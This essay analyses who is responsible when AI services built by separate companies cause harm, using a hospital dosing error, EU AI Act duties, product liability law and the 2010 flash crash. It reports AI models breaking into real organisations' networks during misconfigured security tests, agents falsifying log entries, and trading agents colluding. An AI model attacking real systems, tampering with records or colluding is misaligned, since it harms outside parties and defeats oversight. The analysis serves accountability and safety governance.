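Wei Dai worried in 2019 that developers of single services would treat the consequences as someone else's job. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) provides some evidence for this. It draws on interviews with 27 AI engineers about the harm their systems might do and whose job it was to deal with it. The engineers, all but one of them men, lived in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included employees of eight companies, some of them start-ups and some with more than 100,000 workers, as well as four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects.

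The engineers readily agreed that AI could cause harm, but nearly always thought someone elsewhere in the chain should handle it. A researcher whose method could improve almost any machine-learning model had no particular worries about its use. Another engineer compared his work to making a machine that makes pipes, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. He didn't see how he could stop the harm, since he hadn't made the gun.

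One engineer had assembled translation demonstrations from existing parts. He knew translations could be biased, but he expected the next engineer to know it too, and said that "final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the service. Engineers often described their own decisions in the passive voice. This one said his data "was taken from official available sources", without saying who had chosen it.

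Engineers closer to the customer had more control. The technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality training for the defence industry could decline unsuitable customers. But he was glad that programme managers kept him away from users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Other pressures had little to do with modular design. One engineer had no time in his week to think about responsible AI, and another feared that raising the subject would drive customers away. Several pointed out that a company can't know 10,000 clients as well as it knows ten.

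Some engineers did act. When a client wanted software to track garment workers, one engineer looked through the client's videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She may have been the only person who had looked at the data. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. Nearly half of the engineers brought up privacy laws or similar rules, which gave them an agreed way to discuss at least one kind of harm.

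The study gives Dai's worry reasonable support. It can't show that modular work causes the attitude, because Widder and Nafus had no comparison group of engineers who build whole products by themselves. They found some participants through existing contacts, finished before ChatGPT appeared, and recorded what engineers said about harm rather than how much harm the engineers' products did. Still, a hospital would be unwise to assume that a vendor will look for dangers outside its own component unless someone has explicitly assigned it that job.

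Widder and Nafus want engineers to build working relationships with the people before and after them in the chain, because each of them knows part of what the others need. They prefer this to having every engineer fill in a checklist covering every possible misuse.

### Developer, integrator or deployer?

One answer is to give the foundation model's developer most of the safety work. A single correction to the model can reach every service built on it, and only the developer can choose the original training text. The developer also has money and specialists that a small vendor lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor add that because developers profit from the good uses of their models, it is fair for them to bear some of the cost of the bad ones.

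The reply is that developers can't see how their models are being used. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that lure people to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary request to click a link. Only the page is malicious, and it isn't included in the input to the model that writes the email. The developer could prevent this reliably only by making the model refuse to write emails. The overdose case presents the same difficulty, since 660 mg is the correct dose for a patient who really weighs 132 kg. No amount of training would let a model detect the mistake from those two numbers, though it could be trained to ask for the unit.

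Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects to ruling out safety work on the model as a general rule. Some precautions belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and people have to judge which is best in each case. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is closer to Cullen's than the papers' titles suggest. They accept that developers should train models to refuse to generate sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also think it makes sense to study how often models give wrong medical advice.

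A second answer is that the integrator is responsible. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, bases this answer on Promise Theory, his account of how independent parts cooperate. Its basic rule is that no agent, whether a person, a program or a company, can make a promise on behalf of another. From this he derives the Downstream Principle, under which whoever receives a service decides whether to accept it and is therefore responsible for what they accept. A receiver who doubts one supplier can switch to another or use two at once.

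Burgess goes through a typical AI product step by step. The orchestrating program sends a request to a language model, which returns text recommending an action. The program can follow or ignore the recommendation, and it then calls other tools, whose results it can also accept or reject. The program turns the model's advice into action, however bad the advice is, so Burgess calls the program the focal point of responsibility, on behalf of whoever designed it. It has to protect the user from harm and clean up any damage to outsiders, while its owner has ultimate responsibility for it.

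There is a good argument for making the integrator check what passes between the parts, because nobody else sees all of it. In the hospital case, the integrator could have rejected any weight sent without a unit.

The principle is less convincing as a complete answer, because it extends beyond the integrator. The doctor is downstream of the orchestrator, and the patient is downstream of the doctor. Burgess gives the end user the final responsibility for using the product at all. The patient could refuse the injection, but she cannot tell that the dose is wrong. An integrator has a milder version of this problem when a vendor's model behaves well in every ordinary test but badly in response to a rare cue. Burgess concedes that investigators will seldom find a single culprit and will usually have to compromise. He also suggests that people may one day hold advanced AI agents responsible themselves.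 That would help little here, since the hospital needs someone who can redesign the product and pay for the damage.

The third answer is the deployer, because the harm depends on the setting. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without saying where and how people will use it. A calculator that works well on an adult ward may be dangerous on a ward for newborns, and the hospital decides where to use it. They also think most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses, for example, do more against phishing than attempts to make models refuse.

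Their essay only partly supports this answer. It is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to other failures. Many of the defences they recommend also belong to neither the developer nor the deployer. For instance, an email company runs the scanner.

The deployer may also be unable to learn about a danger. Reed and colleagues give three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, in which case they should have to disclose it. They may not know that they have created a risk, so they should have to test for it. Or the risk may arise only when the parts work together, in which case somebody has to test the whole product before the hospital relies on it.

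Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the organisation that uses the AI, and add duties for suppliers where they shape the risk. This is sensible from the patient's point of view, because she knows the hospital and has never heard of vendor 2. But the hospital can answer to her while vendor 1 and the integrator do most of the separate job of preventing the error.

### How car makers share the work

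Car makers face a similar problem when they buy a part from a company that doesn't know which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, deals with this through the "safety element out of context", a component or piece of software that its maker develops without a particular vehicle in mind.

The maker first assumes how the part will be used and writes down what the part and the car will require of each other. For example, a maker of chips for brake controls might assume that the car will switch to a backup within a fiftieth of a second of a fault signal. It designs and tests the chip on that basis, then gives the integrator its assumptions along with the evidence. The integrator has to compare each assumption with the actual car. If the car takes a tenth of a second to switch, the integrator must change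 the car, have the maker change the chip, or show that the difference doesn't affect safety.

Vendor 2 could likewise state that its calculator needs a weight in kilograms, that a nurse must have taken the weight within the past week, and that the dosing rules apply only to adults. The integrator would then have to show what makes each statement true in this hospital. Software engineers already check connections using assumptions and guarantees. The car makers' method adds a rule about who must write them and who must confirm them.

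A supplier could abuse the method by assuming that "the integrator verifies every dose", which would hand the integrator the whole job. An assumption is fair only if the integrator has the information and access to confirm it.

The method is also harder to apply to a foundation model, which has too many uses to list. In *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026) complain that AI agents still come with informal, unverified descriptions of their abilities that bind no one. They propose "delegation contracts" that would cover the kinds of goal an agent accepts, how uncertain its results are, and how to withdraw its authority. Their paper is a manifesto, and they don't report a trial of the contracts. Even a short statement from the laboratory would help the integrator, provided the laboratory also gave notice of each new version, because a confirmation made for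 the old model may not hold for the new one.

### Recording who did what

Written assumptions help before an accident. To trace harm afterwards, Hu and colleagues propose that every agent system keep a record of its provenance, meaning which component did what, on what information, and which organisation is behind it. They want the record to help people measure each party's contribution, trace the harm back through the system, and spot trouble early enough to step in.

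They define a party's contribution to a harm as

κ = (chance of the harm as events went) − (chance of the harm without that party's relevant decisions)

Suppose the patient had a 90% chance of getting the overdose. A unit check by the integrator would have cut this to 10%, and a careful reading by the doctor would have cut it to 50%. κ is the drop in probability, so it is 0.8 for the integrator and 0.4 for the doctor. Responsibility is proportional to κ, but only for parties that could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If both could have foreseen it and nobody else was involved, the integrator gets two-thirds of the responsibility and the doctor one-third. Any responsibility the formula leaves unassigned goes to institutions that failed to close the gap when they could have, for instance through standards, certification or compensation.

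Hu and colleagues admit that no one can observe κ directly. Investigators would have to estimate it, for example by replaying the recorded events with one decision changed. The formula also doesn't determine how much to set aside for institutions.

A more serious difficulty arises when several parties are at fault. Suppose vendor 1 left out the unit, and the integrator's form had no field for one. Correcting either fault alone would have changed nothing, so on a literal reading both parties have a κ of zero and neither is responsible. Hu and colleagues include a rule against evasion, but it applies only to parties whose κ is above zero. Investigators would have to consider the two faults together, which requires a judgement about who should have done what.

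A good record is still useful, since a log showing that "132" reached the calculator without a unit would explain the overdose in minutes. But the log would contain patients' details, and it would need protection against tampering, since METR found that agents had falsified entries in the records of July's attack on Hugging Face. Hu and colleagues go too far when they call provenance the only viable basis for assigning responsibility, because a complete record of what everybody did doesn't show what each of them owed the patient.

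### Four laboratories and one contractor

In the summer of 2026, several laboratories disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into the systems of real organisations. The laboratories had all used Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. The network was connected to the internet when it should not have been.

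Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in Irregular's environment. The instructions had told Claude, Anthropic's model, that everything was a simulation without internet access. Anthropic blames "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In one incident, the model worked out that its target was real and stopped, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

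OpenAI blamed a faulty configuration of the testing environment. The made-up name of a target happened to match a real website, which the model then attacked. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular replied that this was exactly the issue Anthropic had already disclosed. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular wrote that internet access "was unintentionally made available", a phrase that does not identify who made it available.

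The three tests partly support the laboratories' explanation. Irregular ran the environment, so it was in the best position to find the open connection, and one correction would have protected all its customers. But the laboratories are still partly responsible. Before each series of tests, they could have had someone spend a few minutes trying to open an outside website from inside the environment. Anthropic also wrote the instructions that told Claude there was no internet. AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches* (2026) summarises an investigation by another outlet, Effort, which found that the attacks stopped once engineers told the models not to attack real systems. If this second-hand report is right, a sentence or two in the instructions might have prevented much of the harm. Effort held Anthropic and Irregular jointly responsible for Anthropic's incidents, which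 seems about right.

Burgess wrote his paper in August 2026 with incidents like these in mind, but his principle doesn't settle this one. Each laboratory accepted Irregular's assurance that the network was closed, and Irregular accepted each laboratory's model, so each was downstream of the other. His fallback, the owner of the agent, doesn't help much either, because one company owned the model and the other ran everything around it.

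The car makers' method identifies the missing step more clearly. "No internet access" was a written assumption, and nobody confirmed it.

The records were good enough to trace the harm but did not stop it. Anthropic did not identify the earliest incidents, which dated from April, until late July. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything themselves.

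Nobody seems to have had the job of telling the public how far the problem went. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular says it notified Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in late July. The four companies disclosed their cases separately, with Google last. Only Irregular could have counted all the cases, but *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early August the company declined to say whether other customers were affected. Its later account still gave no total.

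EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) advises organisations that buy AI models to ask who tests them and how the contracts divide responsibility and liability. Contracts can settle what Anthropic and Irregular owe each other, but they do much less for the organisations whose systems Claude entered or for the hospital's patients, none of whom had agreed to any of this.

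### Who does what in the hospital

The tests suggest the following division for the medication assistant. It covers who should do the work, whatever the contracts currently require.

| Duty | Who should do it | Why | What others must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep dangerous knowledge out of the foundation model, and test how the model behaves after adaptation | The laboratory | Only it controls the original training | Reports of failures from the integrator |
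| Return every weight in kilograms, with its date | Vendor 1 | One change serves all its customers | Details from the hospital of how it records weights |
| Reject weights without a unit or a recent date, and state the calculator's other assumptions | Vendor 2 | It knows what its dosing rules need | A form from the integrator with fields for unit and date |
| Confirm every assumption and test the four parts together | The integrator | Only it sees all the connections | Written assumptions and notice of changes from both vendors, the laboratory and the hospital |
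| Limit what each part can reach, and look for places where parts can leave messages for one another | The integrator | It sets the permissions | The hospital's rules on access to patient records |
| Plant known errors and measure how many get past all the checks | The integrator | It can test the checks in combination | Realistic cases from the hospital's pharmacists |
| Keep a log of what passes between the parts | The integrator | The messages pass through its orchestrator | Secure storage and privacy rules from the hospital |
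| Choose the wards and patients, and give doctors time to read drafts | The hospital | It knows its patients and staff | Measured error rates from the integrator |
| Weigh a patient again when the recorded weight is old | The hospital | Nobody else can | A clear warning from the assistant |
| Switch the assistant off if it seems unsafe | The hospital | It is likely to see the harm first | An off switch and a tested manual procedure from the integrator |
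| Warn other customers about a fault | The supplier of the faulty part, or the integrator if the parts fail only in combination | It knows who else uses the product | A prompt report from the hospital |

Some dangers won't fit any row. The integrator should take responsibility for each of these until another organisation agrees in writing to do so, because it is most likely to notice when nobody is responsible. This is a lot of work for what may be a small company, which would have to charge the hospital for it.

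The table has no row for the doctor. She should read each draft and refuse any that looks wrong, but she may have only a few seconds to read it, and the draft in the overdose case gave her no reason to suspect a mistake. If the hospital wants her to catch that kind of mistake, the integrator has to show her the patient's weight, with its unit and date, beside the dose.

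## What the law asks of developers, integrators and deployers

No law divides the work the way that table does. The European Union's AI Act sets out what companies must do before anyone gets hurt, and product liability law determines who pays afterwards. Both are hard to apply to the overdose caused by a weight in pounds, where every part met its specification.

### Three roles in the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Act's three main roles. A provider of a general-purpose model develops a model that can do many tasks. A provider of an AI system supplies an application, usually with a narrower purpose. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the hospital example, the laboratory provides the model, the integrator provides the system and the hospital deploys it.

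The Act has no separate role for a company that joins services together. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) proposes separate roles for model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, which more closely match how companies build these products.

Since August 2025, the laboratory has had to document its model and tell the companies that build on it what the model can and can't do. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk", must also test for large-scale dangers and reduce them. Under a voluntary code of practice, every provider of such a model must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers are also expected to test the model inside larger systems with tools, and the code mentions collusion with other AI systems. The Act and the code would not lead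 the laboratory to look for a missing unit in one hospital's records.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that a general-purpose model is a poor target for rules because its uses have so little in common. Rules for the model alone tend to rely on features such as its size, which are weak evidence of how dangerous a particular use is.

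The integrator's duties are much heavier if the assistant counts as "high-risk", and it probably does. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), one way to qualify is to be a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. These include the law on medical devices, under which software that recommends doses will usually need an assessment. The integrator must then manage risks throughout the product's life. Article 15 also requires it to make the assistant "as resilient as possible" to errors, including those from other systems. An integrator whose form had no field for the unit would struggle to show that it had done this.

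The hospital must follow the integrator's instructions, have competent people oversee the assistant, and monitor how it works. As far as it controls the input data, it must also make sure the data is relevant and representative enough for the assistant's purpose. A weight in pounds is relevant, so the hospital may not have broken this rule. Its position would be worse if the instructions had required all weights to be in kilograms.

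The dose calculator produced the 660 mg, but it may not be an AI system under the Act. The Act covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, and according to the Commission's draft, many programs don't qualify. A calculator that multiplies by figures its developers chose could easily fall outside the definition. But the assistant as a whole contains a language model, so the integrator is still responsible for the calculator as part of it.

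The integrator also cannot avoid the rules by describing the assistant as four harmless programs. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines cover connected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### How a hospital can become a provider

Article 25 of the AI Act moves the duties of a high-risk system's provider to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party in three situations (official text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*).

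| What the organisation does | What it might look like in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system | The hospital sells the assistant to other hospitals under its own brand |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | The hospital replaces the dose calculator with a language model it has fine-tuned |
| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | The hospital buys a general office assistant and uses it to work out doses |

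The hospital would then need to do most of what the integrator does now, including assessing the risks and documenting the system. A contract can allocate the duties differently in the case of rebranding, but the text gives no such option for the other two cases.

The original provider stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, specifies that the original provider must hand over enough technical documentation to check compliance, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing where relevant. It may still protect its trade secrets, so how much it must hand over is open to dispute.

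The original provider does not owe this help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that used a general office assistant for dosing, against the seller's clear terms, would therefore take on a provider's duties without a right to the seller's documents.

Under the draft guidelines, however, a disclaimer isn't enough if the seller's advertising and examples promote high-risk uses. The product then counts as high-risk from the start, and the seller is its provider. So if the seller's website showed doctors using the office assistant to check prescriptions, terms of service that excluded medical use would probably not protect the seller.

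This arrangement generally puts the duty on whoever chose the dangerous use. This makes sense when that organisation can do the work. But a hospital may not realise that an experiment by its IT department has made it a provider, and it may lack the staff to test a language model even if the seller cooperates fully.

### What suppliers must put in writing

Vendor 1 and vendor 2 supply parts of a high-risk system without necessarily being its provider. Article 25(4) requires the provider and each such supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amended text covers suppliers of AI systems, models, tools, services, components and processes. The Omnibus also made breaches of this duty, and of the duty to help a new provider, punishable by fines.

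The integrator would therefore need agreements with the laboratory and both vendors, and probably with the hospital, which supplies the ordering service.

A good agreement could have prevented the overdose by stating what each part assumes and guarantees. But the Act doesn't tell suppliers to list their assumptions, and it doesn't require vendor 1 and vendor 2 to make an agreement with each other. A vague contract promising "reasonable technical assistance" might satisfy both companies' lawyers without specifying the unit. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, may publish standard contract terms, but companies would be free to ignore them.

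Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components don't have to make such agreements. If vendor 1 published its record reader under an open-source licence, the integrator would have to find out for itself what the reader did with units, though it could read the code to do so. The exception doesn't cover general-purpose models, so a laboratory that released its model openly would still need an agreement with the integrator. This could be difficult, because anyone can download an open model without the laboratory knowing.

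### When the duties begin

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports, and it postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act itself, such as certain systems in education and the courts. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, including the hospital's assistant.

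Some products will have even longer to comply. If the integrator sells its first copy in June 2028, it can keep selling that version without meeting the new rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

For a product made of services, much depends on what counts as a significant change. The laboratory may release a new model every few months, and the integrator may change the orchestrator's instructions every week. Replacing the model could alter the assistant's behaviour more than rewriting half of its code, but an integrator might call the replacement routine maintenance. It is also unclear what counts as the "substantial modification" that turns a deployer into a provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE,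 noted in June that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

### Where agents fit badly

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act was designed for products that change little after they go on sale and whose makers have clearly separate roles, while agents often fit neither description. They illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. After Anthropic improved the model and added a second agent as its "CEO", the business did substantially better in the company's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation, so Anthropic had learned rather little from testing it in one office about how it would perform in another.

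A provider can't foresee every such setting, so Gardhouse and colleagues argue that managing the risks has to continue after deployment. The Act requires this for high-risk systems, but it assumes that an integrator or a hospital can manage the risks with the information its suppliers disclose. If that information arrives late or lacks detail, the integrator or hospital has a duty it can't carry out. To stop a faulty agent, the hospital also needs the technical means to monitor and override it.

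They consider tool makers an even harder problem. A search engine or payment service may give an agent most of its power to act, but its maker is usually neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act. The Act requires little of such companies beyond the written agreement.

Even the agreement depends on the integrator knowing its suppliers in advance. Suppose the hospital's orchestrator could search an online marketplace whenever it needed a dose calculator. It might use one company's in the morning and another's in the afternoon. The integrator couldn't sensibly negotiate a contract with every company the orchestrator might choose. But it could limit the orchestrator to suppliers that had already signed one, which would also make the assistant easier to test.

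The Act's idea of accuracy suits some services better than others. Testers can check a dose calculator against a known right answer, but an agent that distributes scarce housing assistance has to weigh fairness against efficiency, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that there may be no single correct decision. It can also be hard to tell whether an agent is high-risk. They cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

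These criticisms are strongest for agents with open-ended jobs. The medication assistant has four known parts, one integrator and a purpose that can be stated in one sentence, so the Act should work tolerably well for it. But the Act wouldn't compensate the patient. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it gives people no right of their own to sue, so they have to rely on other laws.

### Who pays under EU product liability law

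The main EU law for the patient is the new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It will apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by then, and the patient would sue under her country's version. Older products remain under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software.

Under the new directive, software is a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. A component can be a physical part, a piece of software or a "related service", which is a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions, such as a supply of traffic data to a navigation system. The record reader, the calculator and the laboratory's model could therefore all be components of the assistant.

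The patient has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how other products are likely to affect it, including those connected to it. So vendor 1 couldn't defend itself merely by showing that its reader met its specification, because it was foreseeable that another program would use the weight, and a weight without a unit is dangerous.

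| Organisation | Its likely position after the overdose | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Liable as the maker of a defective product | Very little, since the product gave 2.2 times the right dose |
| Vendor 1 | Liable if leaving out the unit made its reader defective | Proof that the defect came from the integrator's design or instructions |
| Vendor 2 | Uncertain, because its calculator accepted a number without a unit | The same proof, or a clear warning that it needed kilograms |
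| Laboratory | Probably not liable, since its model passed the number on as instructed | Evidence of a defect in the model itself |
| Hospital | Probably not liable under the directive, though it made the ordering service, which worked | National law on medical negligence |

The written specification matters to the defence available to vendor 1 and vendor 2. Vendor 1 could argue that the integrator's design caused the defect if the integrator told it to return only a number, but this argument would fail if vendor 1 itself chose to leave out the unit.

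When several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the whole amount from any one of them. Suppose her injury costs her €200,000, and the integrator and vendor 1 are both liable. She can collect all of it from the integrator, which can then try to recover a share from vendor 1. The two companies may take years to settle who should have noticed the pounds, but she doesn't have to wait. If vendor 1 was a small or very small company when it put its reader on the market, the integrator may have agreed in their contract not to recover anything from it, but no contract between the companies can take away the patient's claim.

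The doctor's failure to notice the mistake doesn't reduce what the integrator owes the patient either. The integrator may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital, depending on national law.

A patient would find it hard to prove what happened inside four connected programs. If she can show that her claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume that the product was defective if they refuse. The court will also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's rules apply, a breach of Article 15's resilience requirement could therefore support her claim for compensation.

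From December 2026, an integrator may be liable for a defective assistant, but the AI Act's rules for preventing such defects won't apply until August 2028, nearly twenty months later. In the meantime, medical device law imposes some similar requirements.

### The American rule for component makers

American product liability law is mostly state law, and courts often consult the Restatements, summaries published by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a company that sells a component is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the company took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Otherwise, the maker of a sound component is not liable for what somebody else builds with it.

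The reason for the rule resembles the argument for giving duties to whoever can carry them out most cheaply. A valve company would need a large staff of engineers to check every machine that contains its valves, whereas checking a machine is already its maker's job.

The rule would probably protect vendor 2, because its calculator multiplied correctly and a company that only sells a calculator takes no part in designing the assistant. It is less likely to protect vendor 1, because a patient could argue that any program for reading medical records should keep the units. A court would then have to decide whether vendor 1's program was defective in itself or only unsuited to this calculator. If neither component was defective, the integrator would be the natural defendant.

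The rule could also discourage vendors from helping. Suppose vendor 2 sends two engineers to help the integrator design the form that carries the weight. They may prevent the mistake, but if they miss it, vendor 2 looks more like a company that took a substantial part in the integration. A vendor that only supplied its calculator would be safer in court. Under the Restatement's comments, technical advice alone doesn't count as substantial participation, which reduces the risk of helping. A cautious lawyer might still advise vendor 2 not to send its engineers, whereas the AI Act's written agreements encourage vendors to help.

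Some American courts expect more of component makers. In *Air and Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court considered manufacturers whose ship equipment needed asbestos parts that the Navy added later. It held that a manufacturer must warn users when its product requires a part, the manufacturer has reason to know that the part will make the combined product dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realise this. A dose calculator likewise needs a patient's weight from another source. But the decision covers only maritime law, so state courts needn't follow it in other cases.

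Another difficulty is that American courts disagree about whether software is a product. If a court treats the assistant as a service, the patient generally has to prove negligence. She would usually have to prove negligence against the hospital too, since courts mostly regard hospitals as providing treatment rather than selling products.

### Two cases against suppliers

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested several of these questions. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had worked.

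In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. A judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true, so the order didn't establish what Google had done. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, before a jury had heard the claims or an appeals court had reviewed the order.

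The order therefore suggests how judges may reason, but it doesn't bind other courts. It would help the hospital's patient against the integrator, which designed the app-like product that doctors use. It would help her less against a laboratory that sold the same access to thousands of customers and didn't know about the assistant. Her case against the laboratory would be stronger if its engineers had helped write the orchestrator's instructions.

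*Mobley v. Workday* applied the law to a supplier on different grounds. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it and been turned down every time, and he claimed that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not his employer.

In July 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its software, because Mobley, a job applicant, plausibly alleged that they had handed part of the hiring decision to it. She noted that he received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. She distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet that an employer might use to sort applicants by its own criteria. In May 2025, she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged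 40 or over. Neither order decided whether the software discriminated.

Mobley's argument relies on anti-discrimination laws that also cover an employer's agents, so it wouldn't decide a case about an overdose. But the distinction is useful for services in general. A calculator that applies a fixed formula resembles the spreadsheet. An orchestrator that chooses the drug and writes the order, which a doctor approves after two seconds, is closer to what Mobley described. A company that gives its customers less to decide may therefore find it harder to argue that the customers made the decision.

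### Where nobody is clearly liable

In both the United States and Europe, the integrator is the most likely to pay for the overdose, so the outcome is much less certain when there is no integrator. Suppose the hospital's own staff bought the record reader and the calculator and connected them. In the United States, both vendors could say that their components were sound and that they took no part in connecting them, so the patient would have to prove that the hospital was negligent. She would have a better chance in Europe, because the new directive also treats someone who develops a product for their own use as its manufacturer. The hospital could still argue that a few lines of code connecting two programs did not amount to a new product.

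Assigning responsibility is harder still if no company combined the services or sold them together. Suppose a family doctor's agent sends "weight 132", without a unit, to a hospital's agent. The two organisations bought their agents separately, and the agents found each other through a shared standard. An injured patient could argue that each agent was defective because its maker should have expected it to deal with others, but each maker would blame the other's agent. The AI Act's written agreement wouldn't help, since neither company supplied a part of the other's system.

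Some losses fall outside the European directive even if the cause is obvious. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for their work. It doesn't cover customers who merely paid too much because two trading agents had divided a market between them. Those customers would have to use competition law, which was written with agreements between companies in mind. If each company had only told its agent to earn as much as possible, and neither knew what the agents were doing, it is unclear whether anyone made an agreement.

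## What only regulators can do

If two agents from different companies together harm a patient, each company can examine only its own agent. Some safety work therefore needs someone who can examine agents from all the companies and stop them all at once. Stock markets faced this problem on 6 May 2010, when ordinary trading programs from many firms together produced the "flash crash".

### Twenty minutes in May 2010

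By the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% amid worries about European debt. They then fell another 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price fixed now. Staff from both regulators investigated and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that September.

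According to the report, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company was selling to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini had already dropped by 55% since the morning.

The fund company used a program with a simple rule:

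contracts to sell per minute = 9% × contracts that everyone traded in the previous minute

The rule ignored price and time, and it worked only if heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts. They soon began selling, partly to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. These trades counted as volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. If volume doubles from 100,000 to 200,000 contracts a minute, the rule raises sales from 9,000 to 18,000, even with no new buyers. The company sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size had taken it more than five hours.

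Other traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap E-Minis and selling the matching shares. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

Trading in individual shares then broke down. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after a sudden price move so that people could check for bad data. Each pause was sensible, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers while investors kept sending orders to sell. Some orders went through at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that firms posted only because they had to quote something. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

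The exchange's pause worked because it stopped buyers and sellers together, and no trading firm had the power to order one like it. A firm could stop only its own trading, which had the opposite effect.

The selling program also had a supply chain. According to a *New York Times* summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), Barclays Capital supplied the program and the fund company Waddell & Reed chose its settings.

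### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, replied that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini trading and that its markets had functioned properly. The percentage is correct, but the day's total was inflated by traders passing contracts back and forth. The regulators' report gives a better comparison. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and the fund company's program alone sold about 35,000.

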